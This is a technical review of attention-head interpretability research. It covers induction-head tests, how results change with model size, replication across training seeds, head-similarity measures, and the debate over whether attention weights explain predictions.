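Tests of induction heads need more care. Showing 500 random tokens twice instead of 50 multiplies the number of keys by ten, but it also moves the target ten times further away. Two sets of tests can separate these effects:

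- Plant a pair A B 50 tokens before a final A, and add 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of filler before the pair. The distance stays the same while the number of keys grows.
- Keep the total length at 10,000 tokens and move the pair further from the final A. The number of keys stays the same while the distance grows.

The filler should not contain A, because every extra copy adds another possible target. Each input should begin with the same start token, so that a sink can form in the same place.

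*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares texts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens and points out that low entropy doesn't show whether the attended positions are relevant. For a head with a target pattern, the most informative results at each length are the target mass, the logit gap and the weight on the sink.

Researchers comparing training lengths should test every model at several lengths, including at least one no longer than the shortest training length. In Muhtar and colleagues' experiment, 512 tokens was within the training length of every model except the one trained on 256. The trend also held at 512 tokens, so it isn't just a result of testing models on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Researchers can also match the models on both tokens and updates by halving the number of sequences in each batch whenever they double the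 sequence length. Each update then uses fewer separate sequences, but the models no longer differ thirtyfold in their number of updates.

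## How do the results differ between small and large models?

How closely attention heads match a pattern doesn't steadily increase or decrease as language models get larger. In both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, the best induction head in the largest model tested scored lower than the best one in a mid-sized model. Size also seems to have little effect on when induction heads form during training. However, attention sinks become more common with size in the Llama 3.1 family. Many other reported differences could come from the training data, the architecture or the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) rather than size.

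### Best score, number of matches and share of matches

A larger model usually has more heads, so its best head tends to score higher even if its typical head is no different. Suppose every head's induction score comes from the same exponential distribution with an average of 0.05, so that most scores are close to zero:

| Heads in the model | Average score of the best head | Heads above 0.2 | Share above 0.2 |
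|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 1.8% |
| 144 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 1.8% |
| 1,024 | 0.38 | 19 | 1.8% |

A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw 144 heads at random from the largest model and average the best score in each draw.

In real models, the number of heads above a threshold, their share of all heads and the best head's score can move in different directions. Xu compared a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model with Pythia 410M. The number of heads with an induction ratio of at least 50× was five or six in the smaller model (Xu gives both figures) and 11 in the larger one. But their share fell from about 4% to 2.9%, and the best ratio fell from 681× to 203×. If Xu calculated the ratio by dividing by the attention measured on the other positions, the best head's weight on the target fell from about 0.73 to 0.44.

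A model with more parameters can have fewer attention heads. Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 1B has 128, so the smaller model is more likely to contain a head with an extreme score.

### Early results on depth and score distributions

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads at different depths in different models:

| Models | Where induction heads formed |
|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 to 6 layers | Last layer |
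| With feed-forward networks, 5 and 6 layers | Mostly the second-to-last layer |
| With feed-forward networks, 24 and 40 layers | Mostly the first half of the model |

The basic induction circuit needs only two layers, so in a deep model it can form in the early layers, leaving many later layers to process what it copies. Small models have induction heads in their final layers, but a researcher who looked only there in a large model would miss most of them.

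The distribution of scores was also sharper in the small models, which presumably means a cleaner split between high-scoring and low-scoring heads. Olsson and colleagues give no reason. The difference may arise because deeper models have more heads that match loosely, like the rhyme head in Claude Haiku 3.5. The larger models also included local heads, which can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. In the test with 25 repeated tokens, the nearest target is 24 positions back, so a local head with a shorter window scores zero whatever it has learned, and this alone would change the distribution.

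In deeper models, a high prefix-matching score is weaker evidence that a head is an induction head. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored high on prefix matching but negative on copying. These heads attended to the right token but raised the scores of other tokens more than that token's score, so they don't meet the paper's definition of an induction head.

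In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured prefix matching in Llama-3-8B on 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the 1,024 heads, or roughly 31, scored at least 0.3, and some scored up to 0.98. Scores that high are possible only if Crosbie and Shutova added up each query's attention to all the earlier copies. They didn't require a high copying score, so the 31 may include heads that match without copying.

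### Is the share of specialised heads constant?

Xu reports that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models of different sizes. Xu ranked heads by how varied their outputs were during training, then counted the heads at the top of the ranking that had a ratio of at least 30× for one of six attention patterns.

| Model | All heads | Heads examined | Heads with a pattern | Share of those examined | Share of all heads |
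|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style 124M | 144 | 30 | 28 | 93% | 19.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 18.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 80 | 65 | 81% | 16.9% |

The share of heads is constant largely because of the method. Xu examined 20.8% of the heads in each model, so the final share could not exceed 20.8%. Xu also describes the range of sizes as eightfold, but the largest model in this comparison is 3.3 times the size of the smallest.

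The count leaves out many heads that pass the same 30× cutoff. One of the six patterns is having the first token as the main target, and at least 70% of all heads in Pythia 410M fit it, compared with 20% in the 124M model. None of the 124M model's first-token heads was among the 30 examined. Counting every head would therefore put the specialised share at 39% or more for the 124M model and 70% or more for Pythia 410M. If first-token heads don't count as specialised, the shares in the table's last column fall as model size increases, from 19% to about 15% and then 12%.

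Xu presents a second measurement as independent support. The share of heads that favoured the induction target more than the random-target baseline was 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M. But this differs from the first measurement because it includes heads with only a weak preference for one pattern. In the three models with about a billion active parameters, the share was 25.8% (Pythia 1B), 4.7% (OLMo 1B) and 27.3% (OLMoE 1B-7B). Xu concludes that the share is constant only within a model family and range of sizes. Even within the Pythia family, the share rises from about 18% to 26%.

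Xu links these differences to how many heads attend mainly to the first token. The figures don't support this link well, because at least 70% of heads do so in both OLMo and OLMoE, yet these two models have the lowest and highest shares.

The sinks make labels misleading. When Xu labelled each examined head by its highest ratio, the number of induction heads fell from five in the 124M model to two in Pythia 160M and one in Pythia 410M. Testing all of Pythia 410M's heads for induction alone found the 11 mentioned above. Across the models from 124 million to about a billion active parameters, the induction circuits had between 3 and 11 heads, with the most in Pythia 410M and no clear trend with size.

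Xu also found exactly one head with an extreme previous-token ratio in each of the three smaller models, at 27,776×, 81,792× and 23,634×. All three heads put a weight of about 0.99 or more on the previous token, despite the large differences in ratio. This pattern is weaker in the larger models. Pythia 1B has two heads with ratios above a million, and the top three ratios in OLMoE are fairly close together, at 5,178×, 2,369× and 2,088×.

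### When induction heads form

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for how much training a model needs before induction heads appear. The paper tracks the best prefix-matching score during training, fits three straight segments to the curve and takes the end of the first flat segment as the starting point. If B is the number of sequences in each training update (the batch size) and C is the context length in tokens, the number of updates U before this point is

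$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Each update processes B × C tokens, so the number of training tokens N is

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Model size doesn't appear in either formula. For two of the training set-ups in the study, they predict:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

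The second row is the set-up for the Pythia models. Someone comparing a small model trained as in the first row with a large Pythia model could therefore wrongly conclude that the larger size makes induction heads form after eighteen times as many tokens. The difference comes from the batch size and context length.

The paper fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When it included model size as a third variable, the estimated effect of size was almost zero (p = 0.966). The 95% confidence interval for a tenfold larger model ranges from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. For comparison, a tenfold larger batch reduces the number of updates by 57%. The evidence therefore rules out a large effect of size over this range, but not a modest one. The models trained for the study had at most 350 million parameters, and all the larger ones were Pythia models.

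The constant probably depends on other details of training too. Olsson and colleagues' small models processed about a million tokens per update with a context of 8,192. The formula predicts the change at 370 million tokens for these settings, but it came at 1 to 3 billion. Gradually increasing the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens may have delayed it, and the context was longer than any used to fit the formula. Their results also suggest that model size matters little. The models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters used the same number of tokens per update early in training, and their induction heads formed in roughly the same window, though the saved checkpoints were too far apart for more than a rough comparison.

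### Measurements on larger open models

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested three sizes of Pythia and three of Qwen2.5 on 200 random sequences, each containing a planted pair A B and ending in A. The last column shows how many successive ablations it took to do 80% damage to the model's performance on this test.

| Model | Heads | Best head's score | Ablations for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
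| Pythia 160M | 144 | 0.67 | more than 20 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 0.88 | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 0.77 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 0.97 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0.87 | 6 |

In both families, the best head scores lower in the largest model than in the middle one, although the largest has more than twice as many heads. The score is probably the head's attention weight on the target. Venkatesh generally defines it as the damage from ablating the head, but that definition doesn't fit Pythia 160M, where the best head scores 0.67 although ablating up to 20 heads does no meaningful damage.

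Venkatesh attributes the contrast in the last column to grouped-query attention. In Qwen2.5, six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, while each Pythia head has its own. The contrast may partly reflect how Venkatesh counts ablations. If each ablation in Qwen2.5 removed a shared value, it would affect six or seven heads at once. The three models would then need to lose 14, 36 and 42 heads, similar to Pythia's 22 and 28. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, so isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require models that are otherwise identical.

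Venkatesh's result for Pythia 160M seems to conflict with Xu's. Venkatesh reports no measurable induction circuit in this model because its average loss on the test was much worse than random guessing. Xu found that the model answered 4.7% of a similar test correctly, and that removing two heads reduced this to 0.05%. Both results can be true if the model is right on a few sequences and confidently wrong on many others. The best head's score of 0.67 also suggests that the attention pattern is present.

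The clearest evidence for an effect of size comes from attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues report that the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 73% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. They had predicted this because each layer mixes information between tokens, so a deeper model risks making the tokens' vectors too similar. Attending to a first token with a small value vector limits the mixing. These percentages aren't comparable with the 99% that Gu and colleagues found in LLaMA3-8B using a cutoff of 0.3, and probably reflect a stricter cutoff.

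### What else could explain the differences

Training data can change a model's scores even when its size stays the same. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* reports generally lower prefix-matching scores in SpiritLM than in Llama-2-7B, the text model that was trained further on speech to make SpiritLM. Bajaj and colleagues found that induction scores were higher after instruction tuning in Gemma, especially in the later layers, but lower in Llama and Mistral.

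The amount of repetition in the data also matters. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* trained 60 two-layer models of the same size on text that varied in how often a token A reappeared after having been followed by B, and how often B then followed it again. For the fitted best score to reach 0.5, B had to follow about 37% of the time when such repeats of A made up 10% of tokens, and about 89% of the time when they made up 1%. Tokenisers also affect repetition, because splitting words into pieces creates more repeated pairs.

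Large models often train with larger batches, and in the same paper larger batches led to lower final scores. But every model in that paper trained on a billion tokens, so those with larger batches also had fewer updates.

A change in the training data can also affect small and large models differently. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, compared changes in induction scores in two Pythia models. In the 14M model, the scores mostly moved in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the 160M model, some heads weakened considerably while others strengthened. The best or average score across heads could hide these opposing changes.

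The number and size of attention heads can vary independently of the number of parameters. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) varied the number of heads in a modified transformer while keeping their total width at 512. With more, smaller heads, average attention entropy fell from 3.2 to 2.1 and the heads' patterns became more distinct. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that fewer, larger heads strengthened attention sinks when total width stayed the same, while adding heads of the same size had little effect. Head size doesn't explain the trend in Llama 3.1, because both models use heads of width 128.

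Architecture may also affect where induction heads form. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model with multi-head latent attention, which computes keys and values from one compressed vector per token. It detected five induction heads among the model's 192 heads, all in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to form in the same layer. But induction heads also formed in a single layer in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, which had no such compression, so testing this explanation requires comparison with an otherwise similar model that lacks the compression.

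The Pythia models are a good starting point for isolating the effect of size because they share their training data, tokeniser, batch size and context length, but their shapes differ. Pythia 410M has 24 layers and heads of width 64, while Pythia 1B has 16 layers and heads of width 256. Depth can matter on its own, as it did in the k-hop task, so a cleaner test would vary depth, head count and head width one at a time.

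## Do models trained from different random seeds give the same result?

Models that differ only in their random seed usually all develop a head with the expected pattern, at about the same point in training. But the layer containing that head often differs between runs, and the other heads correspond only loosely. Anyone claiming that a result "replicates across seeds" should therefore say whether every run has some head with the pattern, whether that head is always in the same layer, or whether each head in one run has a counterpart in the others.

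### Head numbers are arbitrary

Head 3 in one run has no special connection to head 3 in the same layer of another run. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping heads 3 and 7 along with all their matrices wouldn't change the model's predictions. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orderings, and each run ends up with one of them by chance. Researchers therefore have to match heads by what they do before comparing them across runs. Layer numbers are more meaningful, because each layer builds on the output of the earlier ones.

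Head numbers correspond across runs that start from the same weights, but the same heads may still not specialise. *What Survives the Reset* trained a 12-layer model three times from the same random weights, changing only the tokens' initial vectors, the order of the data and the tokeniser. Across the three runs, 12 of the 144 heads reached an induction score above 0.3, and none did so in more than one run. Chance would produce the same result, since two random sets of four heads out of 144 share 0.11 heads on average.

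When the three runs started instead from a model that had already learned induction from English text, only four heads passed the cutoff in at least one run, and three of those passed in all three runs. Fine-tuned versions of one model probably inherit the same heads, so they are a poor substitute for separate training runs.

### The same pattern in different layers

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used ten English stories to measure attention to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, the best head's score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens.

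The curves for two models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was still 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly, so the step at which they rise is better evidence that the runs agree.

The heads' locations were less consistent. Pythia 14M has six layers, and its strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, report a similar split for attention from an ambiguous noun to the word that clarifies it, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". The strongest head for this pattern was in layer 3 in about half of the nine seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

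The two studies are not independent evidence, because both used the same nine models and always put the clarifying word just before the noun. They may have measured the same heads. When Rivière and Trott inserted phrases such as "kind of" between the clarifying word and the noun, the strongest head in the main release of Pythia 14M attended mainly to the word just before the noun.

A researcher who looked only at layer 3 would miss the pattern in about half of these models. The same problem arises with bracket sequences. Sharma and colleagues found the specialised attention in the second layer of their two-layer models, but one additional seed reached comparable accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer. Searching every layer would avoid counting such a run as a failure.

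A model with more layers has more places to build the same circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a three-layer transformer from several thousand seeds and found that the initial weights affected which of three induction circuits dominated. The three circuits are presumably the three ways to place a previous-token head and a later induction head in three layers. The paper identified the dominant circuit by keeping one circuit at a time and checking which gave the best predictions, so the result doesn't depend on how the attention matrices look.

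Timing seems to vary much less. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* repeated six combinations of batch size and context length with three seeds each. The confidence intervals for when induction heads appeared were narrow, and the paper's formula fitted all three seeds well. The test covered only timing, and the paper's main model has just two layers, so the location of its induction heads could not have varied much anyway.

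### Comparing every head in a layer

Scoring one pattern at a time leaves out heads whose pattern nobody has named. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the attention matrices of different runs with each other, without a target pattern.

They trained 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward networks, and trained using Adam or AdamW. The other two were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, trained using Adam and using AdamW. They trained each small configuration 50 times and each GPT-2 configuration five times.

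To score a head, they chose one run as the reference and followed these steps:

1. Run both models on the same 100 prompts, and flatten each head's attention matrix into one long list of weights for each prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the reference head and every head in the same layer of another run, averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat for every other run and take the mean.

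If m is the reference run, i is the head and N is the number of runs, the score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_j\ \overline{\cos}\left(A_i^{(m)}, A_j^{(n)}\right)$$

where the bar means the average over prompts. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. The last layers scored higher again. The least stable layer was also around the middle in most of the other 8-layer and 12-layer models.

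| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Depth, from 2 to 12 layers | The gap between the most and least stable layers widened |
| Heads per layer, 8 or 16 | The gap was slightly larger with 8 |
| Prompt length, from 5 to 50 words | Similarity fell sharply, especially in the middle layers |
| AdamW instead of Adam | Similarity rose clearly in 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward networks |

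AdamW barely changed how well the models predicted text. It applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, differently from Adam. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations, but eight of these have only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. In the deeper models it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, so the link is plausible but varies in strength.

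Bali and colleagues also let each head match a head in any layer of the other run. Most best matches still came from the same or a nearby layer, though they were more spread out in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the matches are not arbitrary, because random matches in an 8-layer model would come from the same layer only one time in eight.

### Can different heads get a high similarity score?

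Suppose two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token and 0.1 on one other token, but not the same one. The heads disagree completely about which other token to read. Their cosine similarity is nevertheless

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.988$$

The cosine similarity would be 0 without the first token. Raw cosine similarity can therefore be close to 1 in a layer full of attention sinks, even if no two heads look for the same information.

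Short prompts also raise the score, because the early rows of an attention matrix leave little room for heads to differ. Compare a perfect previous-token head with a head that attends evenly to everything visible. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{n}}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Neither head has changed its behaviour. Some of the fall that Bali and colleagues found on longer prompts is therefore likely to come from the measure, although they attribute it to more varied interactions between tokens.

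More diffuse attention has a similar effect. Suppose two heads see ten keys, and each favours a different one and spreads the rest of its attention evenly. If each favoured key gets 0.9 of its head's attention, the cosine similarity between the heads is 0.03. If it gets 0.3, the similarity is 0.66, although the heads still favour different keys. Smaller query weights tend to make attention more diffuse, so AdamW could raise the score without making the favoured keys any more reproducible. Measuring how concentrated the heads' attention is under both algorithms would help to separate the two explanations.

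Taking the best match inflates the score further. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, with an average of 0.5. The highest of eight such similarities would average 0.73, and the highest of 16 would average 0.76, so a score of 0.70 would be no better than chance. Having more candidates may also be why the middle layers of 16-head models seemed slightly more stable.

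The method also allows several reference heads to match the same head in the other run. Suppose a layer in the reference run has three first-token heads and one previous-token head. In another run, the same layer has one first-token head, one previous-token head, one induction head and one duplicate-token head. All four reference heads have a perfect match, so the layer scores 1.0. If the other run were the reference, the induction and duplicate-token heads would have no good match. A one-to-one matching, which uses each head only once, would pair only two of the four heads well in either direction.

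### A baseline for the best match

The most useful baseline is the best match between a head and the other heads in its own layer and run. If a head resembles one of its neighbours as closely as it resembles its supposed counterpart in another run, the match doesn't identify a particular head. If S is the score between runs and B is this baseline, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{S - B}{1 - B}$$

It is 0 when the other run offers no closer match than the head's own neighbours, and 1 when the match is perfect. Two imaginary layers show how much this can matter:

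| | Layer of similar heads | Layer of distinct heads |
|---|---|---|
| Best match in another run | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Best match among neighbours | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Adjusted score | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The layer with the lower raw score has the better adjusted score. This could also happen in real models, because Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were much less similar to their neighbours than heads in the early and late layers were. The dip in the middle may partly reflect this difference. Their within-layer figures aren't enough to tell, because they average over neighbours instead of taking the best match, and the printed formula seems to include each head's perfect similarity with itself.

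This baseline is also misleading when a run has two genuine previous-token heads. Each is a near-perfect match for the other, so the adjusted score will be low even if every run has the same two heads. For a named pattern, comparing the target mass of the best heads in each run is simpler and avoids this problem.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, was consistently more stable than the heads. They measured the residual stream's stability with centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities among a set of vectors in one run with the similarities among the corresponding vectors in another. This measure sensibly ignores rotations of the vectors, because two runs can encode the same information in different directions. But the heads were compared by the cosine similarity of their attention matrices, which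 is on a different scale, so a higher value for the residual stream doesn't by itself show that it is more stable. The finding is plausible, since many combinations of heads can add up to similar vectors, but the comparison needs a chance baseline for each measure.

### Six runs that learned the same task

Xu trained the 51-million-parameter secret-code model from six seeds, and all six runs learned to repeat the code. The four first-layer heads described earlier came from seed 42. In each run, Xu selected the heads whose outputs became much more varied as the model learned the task:

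| Seed | Selected heads, with layers numbered from 0 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 42 | Layer 0: heads 3, 6, 14, 15 |
| 271 | Layer 6: 1, 10. Layer 7: 9, 15 |
| 149 | Layer 6: 2, 5, 6, 7. Layer 7: 13 |
| 256 | Layer 5: 10. Layer 6: 2, 4. Layer 7: 6, 13 |
| 123 | Layer 5: 5. Layer 6: 5, 11. Layer 7: 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | Layer 5: 7, 14, 15. Layer 7: 0, 5 |

The selected heads are all in the first layer in one run and all in the last three layers in the other five. Head 13 of layer 7 appears in three runs, but this is probably a coincidence because head numbers within a layer are arbitrary. Xu selected the heads by their outputs and reports their attention to the code only for seed 42, so the table doesn't show that the other runs' heads share that attention pattern.

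Xu then removed each of two runs' selected heads from both models. The table gives the accuracy on the code task:

| Heads removed | Seed 42 | Seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Seed 42's selection, in layer 0 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Seed 271's selection, in layers 6 and 7 | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

The seed 42 model depends on its layer 0 heads and hardly uses the late layers for this task. Removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 still left its accuracy at 82.6%. In the seed 271 model, removing the heads selected for seed 42 did as much damage as removing its own selected heads. This conflicts with Xu's summary of the cross-ablations among all six seeds, which reports that removing another seed's heads had no effect.

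Xu concludes that both models use the same four heads in layer 0. That would be an unlikely coincidence, since there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16. More likely, several heads in layer 0 of seed 271 matter, so removing almost any four does some damage. Even if only four matter, a random choice of four would include at least one of them 73% of the time. Removing random layer 0 heads from seed 271 would test this, but Xu doesn't report that control.

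The selection may also have missed some of seed 271's important heads. The selected heads scored about 9 to 11, and Xu reports only that no layer 0 head exceeded 11. The gap between the selected heads and the others was much clearer in seed 42, where the selected heads scored 20 to 23 and the others no more than 12.

The two models had similar accuracy on the original test, but on a harder test with longer gaps and distractors, seed 271 reached 66% and seed 42 reached 33%. A head in layer 0 has access only to each token's identity and position, so it may find the code by recognising typical code words, which distractors could make unreliable.

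### Different numbers of heads for one task

If two training runs need different numbers of heads, their heads can't correspond one to one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied ten runs of Pythia 160M on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They copied the outputs of a few heads from a source prompt into another prompt with a different answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the source prompt's answer on more than 90% of prompts.

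All ten runs got between 91% and 99% of the sentences right, but one head was sufficient in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

The 90% cutoff exaggerates small differences, and the result also changes within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the smallest sufficient set changed size 12 times between successive checkpoints while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. The share of prompts on which that run's best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%. Some of the variation among the ten final models may therefore come from when training stopped. Comparing several late checkpoints of each run would show how much of the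 variation is between seeds.

Some training recipes give more consistent results. He and colleagues also tested five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their seed, and all five needed exactly two heads. But Wen and colleagues' 40 bracket models had very different attention patterns from run to run.

### How many runs are needed?

Five matching results out of five sound conclusive, but they are weak evidence about how often the result would occur in further runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in n independent runs is $p^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lowest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

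$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five runs this is 0.55. So although all five models needed two heads, the same training recipe could still produce models that need a different number almost half the time.

| Runs, all with the same result | Lowest compatible rate | Chance of missing a variant that occurs in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 9 | 72% | 39% |
| 29 | 90% | 5% |
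| 50 | 94% | 0.5% |

A few runs can disprove a claim that something always happens. For example, one seed with its circuit in layer 0 shows that the circuit isn't always in the late layers. But one seed in six gives a poor estimate of how common that is, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 64%.

Estimating an average takes fewer runs if the results vary little. With three runs, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.2 for five runs and 0.8 for nine. Three seeds can therefore be enough to estimate when induction heads appear, if they appear at similar points in training, but not to find out whether one run in ten uses a different circuit.

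The number of runs matters more than the number of comparisons. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run affects 40% of the comparisons. With a single reference run, as in Bali and colleagues' method, an unusual reference affects every comparison. Using each run as the reference in turn, and resampling whole runs to estimate the uncertainty, would address both problems.

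Training dozens of large language models is usually too expensive, but researchers can look for rare variants in small models first. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* scanned several thousand seeds in a few hours on eight GPUs. Researchers can then check whether these variants appear in the few larger runs available. For each run, they can report the best score, the layer where it occurs and the number of matching heads, instead of only an average.

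## Does a head that shows the pattern do the work?

A head can match its target pattern almost perfectly and still add next to nothing to the prediction, because attention weights don't show what information the head moves or how later layers use it. Even a head that does improve the prediction may work differently from the hypothesis. In one small model whose induction heads attended where expected, the standard account of the induction circuit explained only about a third of the heads' benefit to the predictions.

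### A high weight with almost no effect

A head's output at query position i is a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j$$

Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector at position j after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Suppose a query sees two tokens, and the vectors have only two numbers each:

| Token | Attention weight | Vector $\tilde{v}$ | What the token adds |
|---|---|---|---|
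| Start token | 0.9 | (0, 0.01) | (0, 0.009) |
| "cat" | 0.1 | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |

The output is (0.2, 0.009). Deleting the start token's contribution would shorten it by about 0.1%, although that token gets 90% of the attention. Deleting the contribution from "cat" would shorten it by more than 95%.

A large output doesn't guarantee an effect either. Another head may cancel it, or the later layers may not respond to it.

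### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

This question predates most work on circuits. Before transformers became standard, many language models used a recurrent network, which reads text word by word and updates a running state, followed by a single attention layer. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a prediction.

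Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on models for classifying text, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the weights explain a prediction, they argued, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure (how much the output responds to a small change in a word) averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when Jain and Wallace replaced them with constructed weights that highlighted "was".

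Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

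"Attention is not not Explanation" also trained the model with uniform attention, which is still a useful test. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 (it fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). The model hardly needs learned attention for these tasks, so finding alternative weights proves little. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention did contribute.

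Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights contain information about which words matter, they should help this model too. Some of the weights were adversarial, taken from models trained to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
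|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights performed better than the uniform ones on every task, so they were not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did much worse than the original ones on three tasks but equally well on anaemia, so the anaemia results give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

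*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. They also defined "explanation" differently. Jain and Wallace's warning holds for anyone trying to identify the words responsible for a prediction. A recurrent network mixes in information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the weight on a position doesn't apply only to the word there. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Later layers of a transformer have the same problem because earlier heads have already moved information between positions.

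A claim about a circuit is narrower, namely that a particular head moves particular information. Researchers can test this by intervening on the head. The claim can be true even if other weights would give the same output.

### Accounting for the values

The critique also led to better measures. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods, lists several, including a 2020 proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues to take the size of the transformed vectors into account. Value-weighted attention does this by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it moves:

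$$A_{ij}\,\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert$$

In the two-token example, the start token gets 0.009 and "cat" gets 0.2. But this measure ignores direction, so it misses vectors that cancel, as finished pairs of brackets can in some bracket models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose contribution weights, which measure how far each token's part points in the direction of the whole output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ A_{ij}\tilde{v}_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

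The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The contribution weights in a row sum to 1, but a token that opposes the output has a negative one. Suppose a head attends to three tokens, two of which cancel:

| Token | Attention weight | Vector $\tilde{v}$ | Value-weighted attention | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | (0, −1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 |

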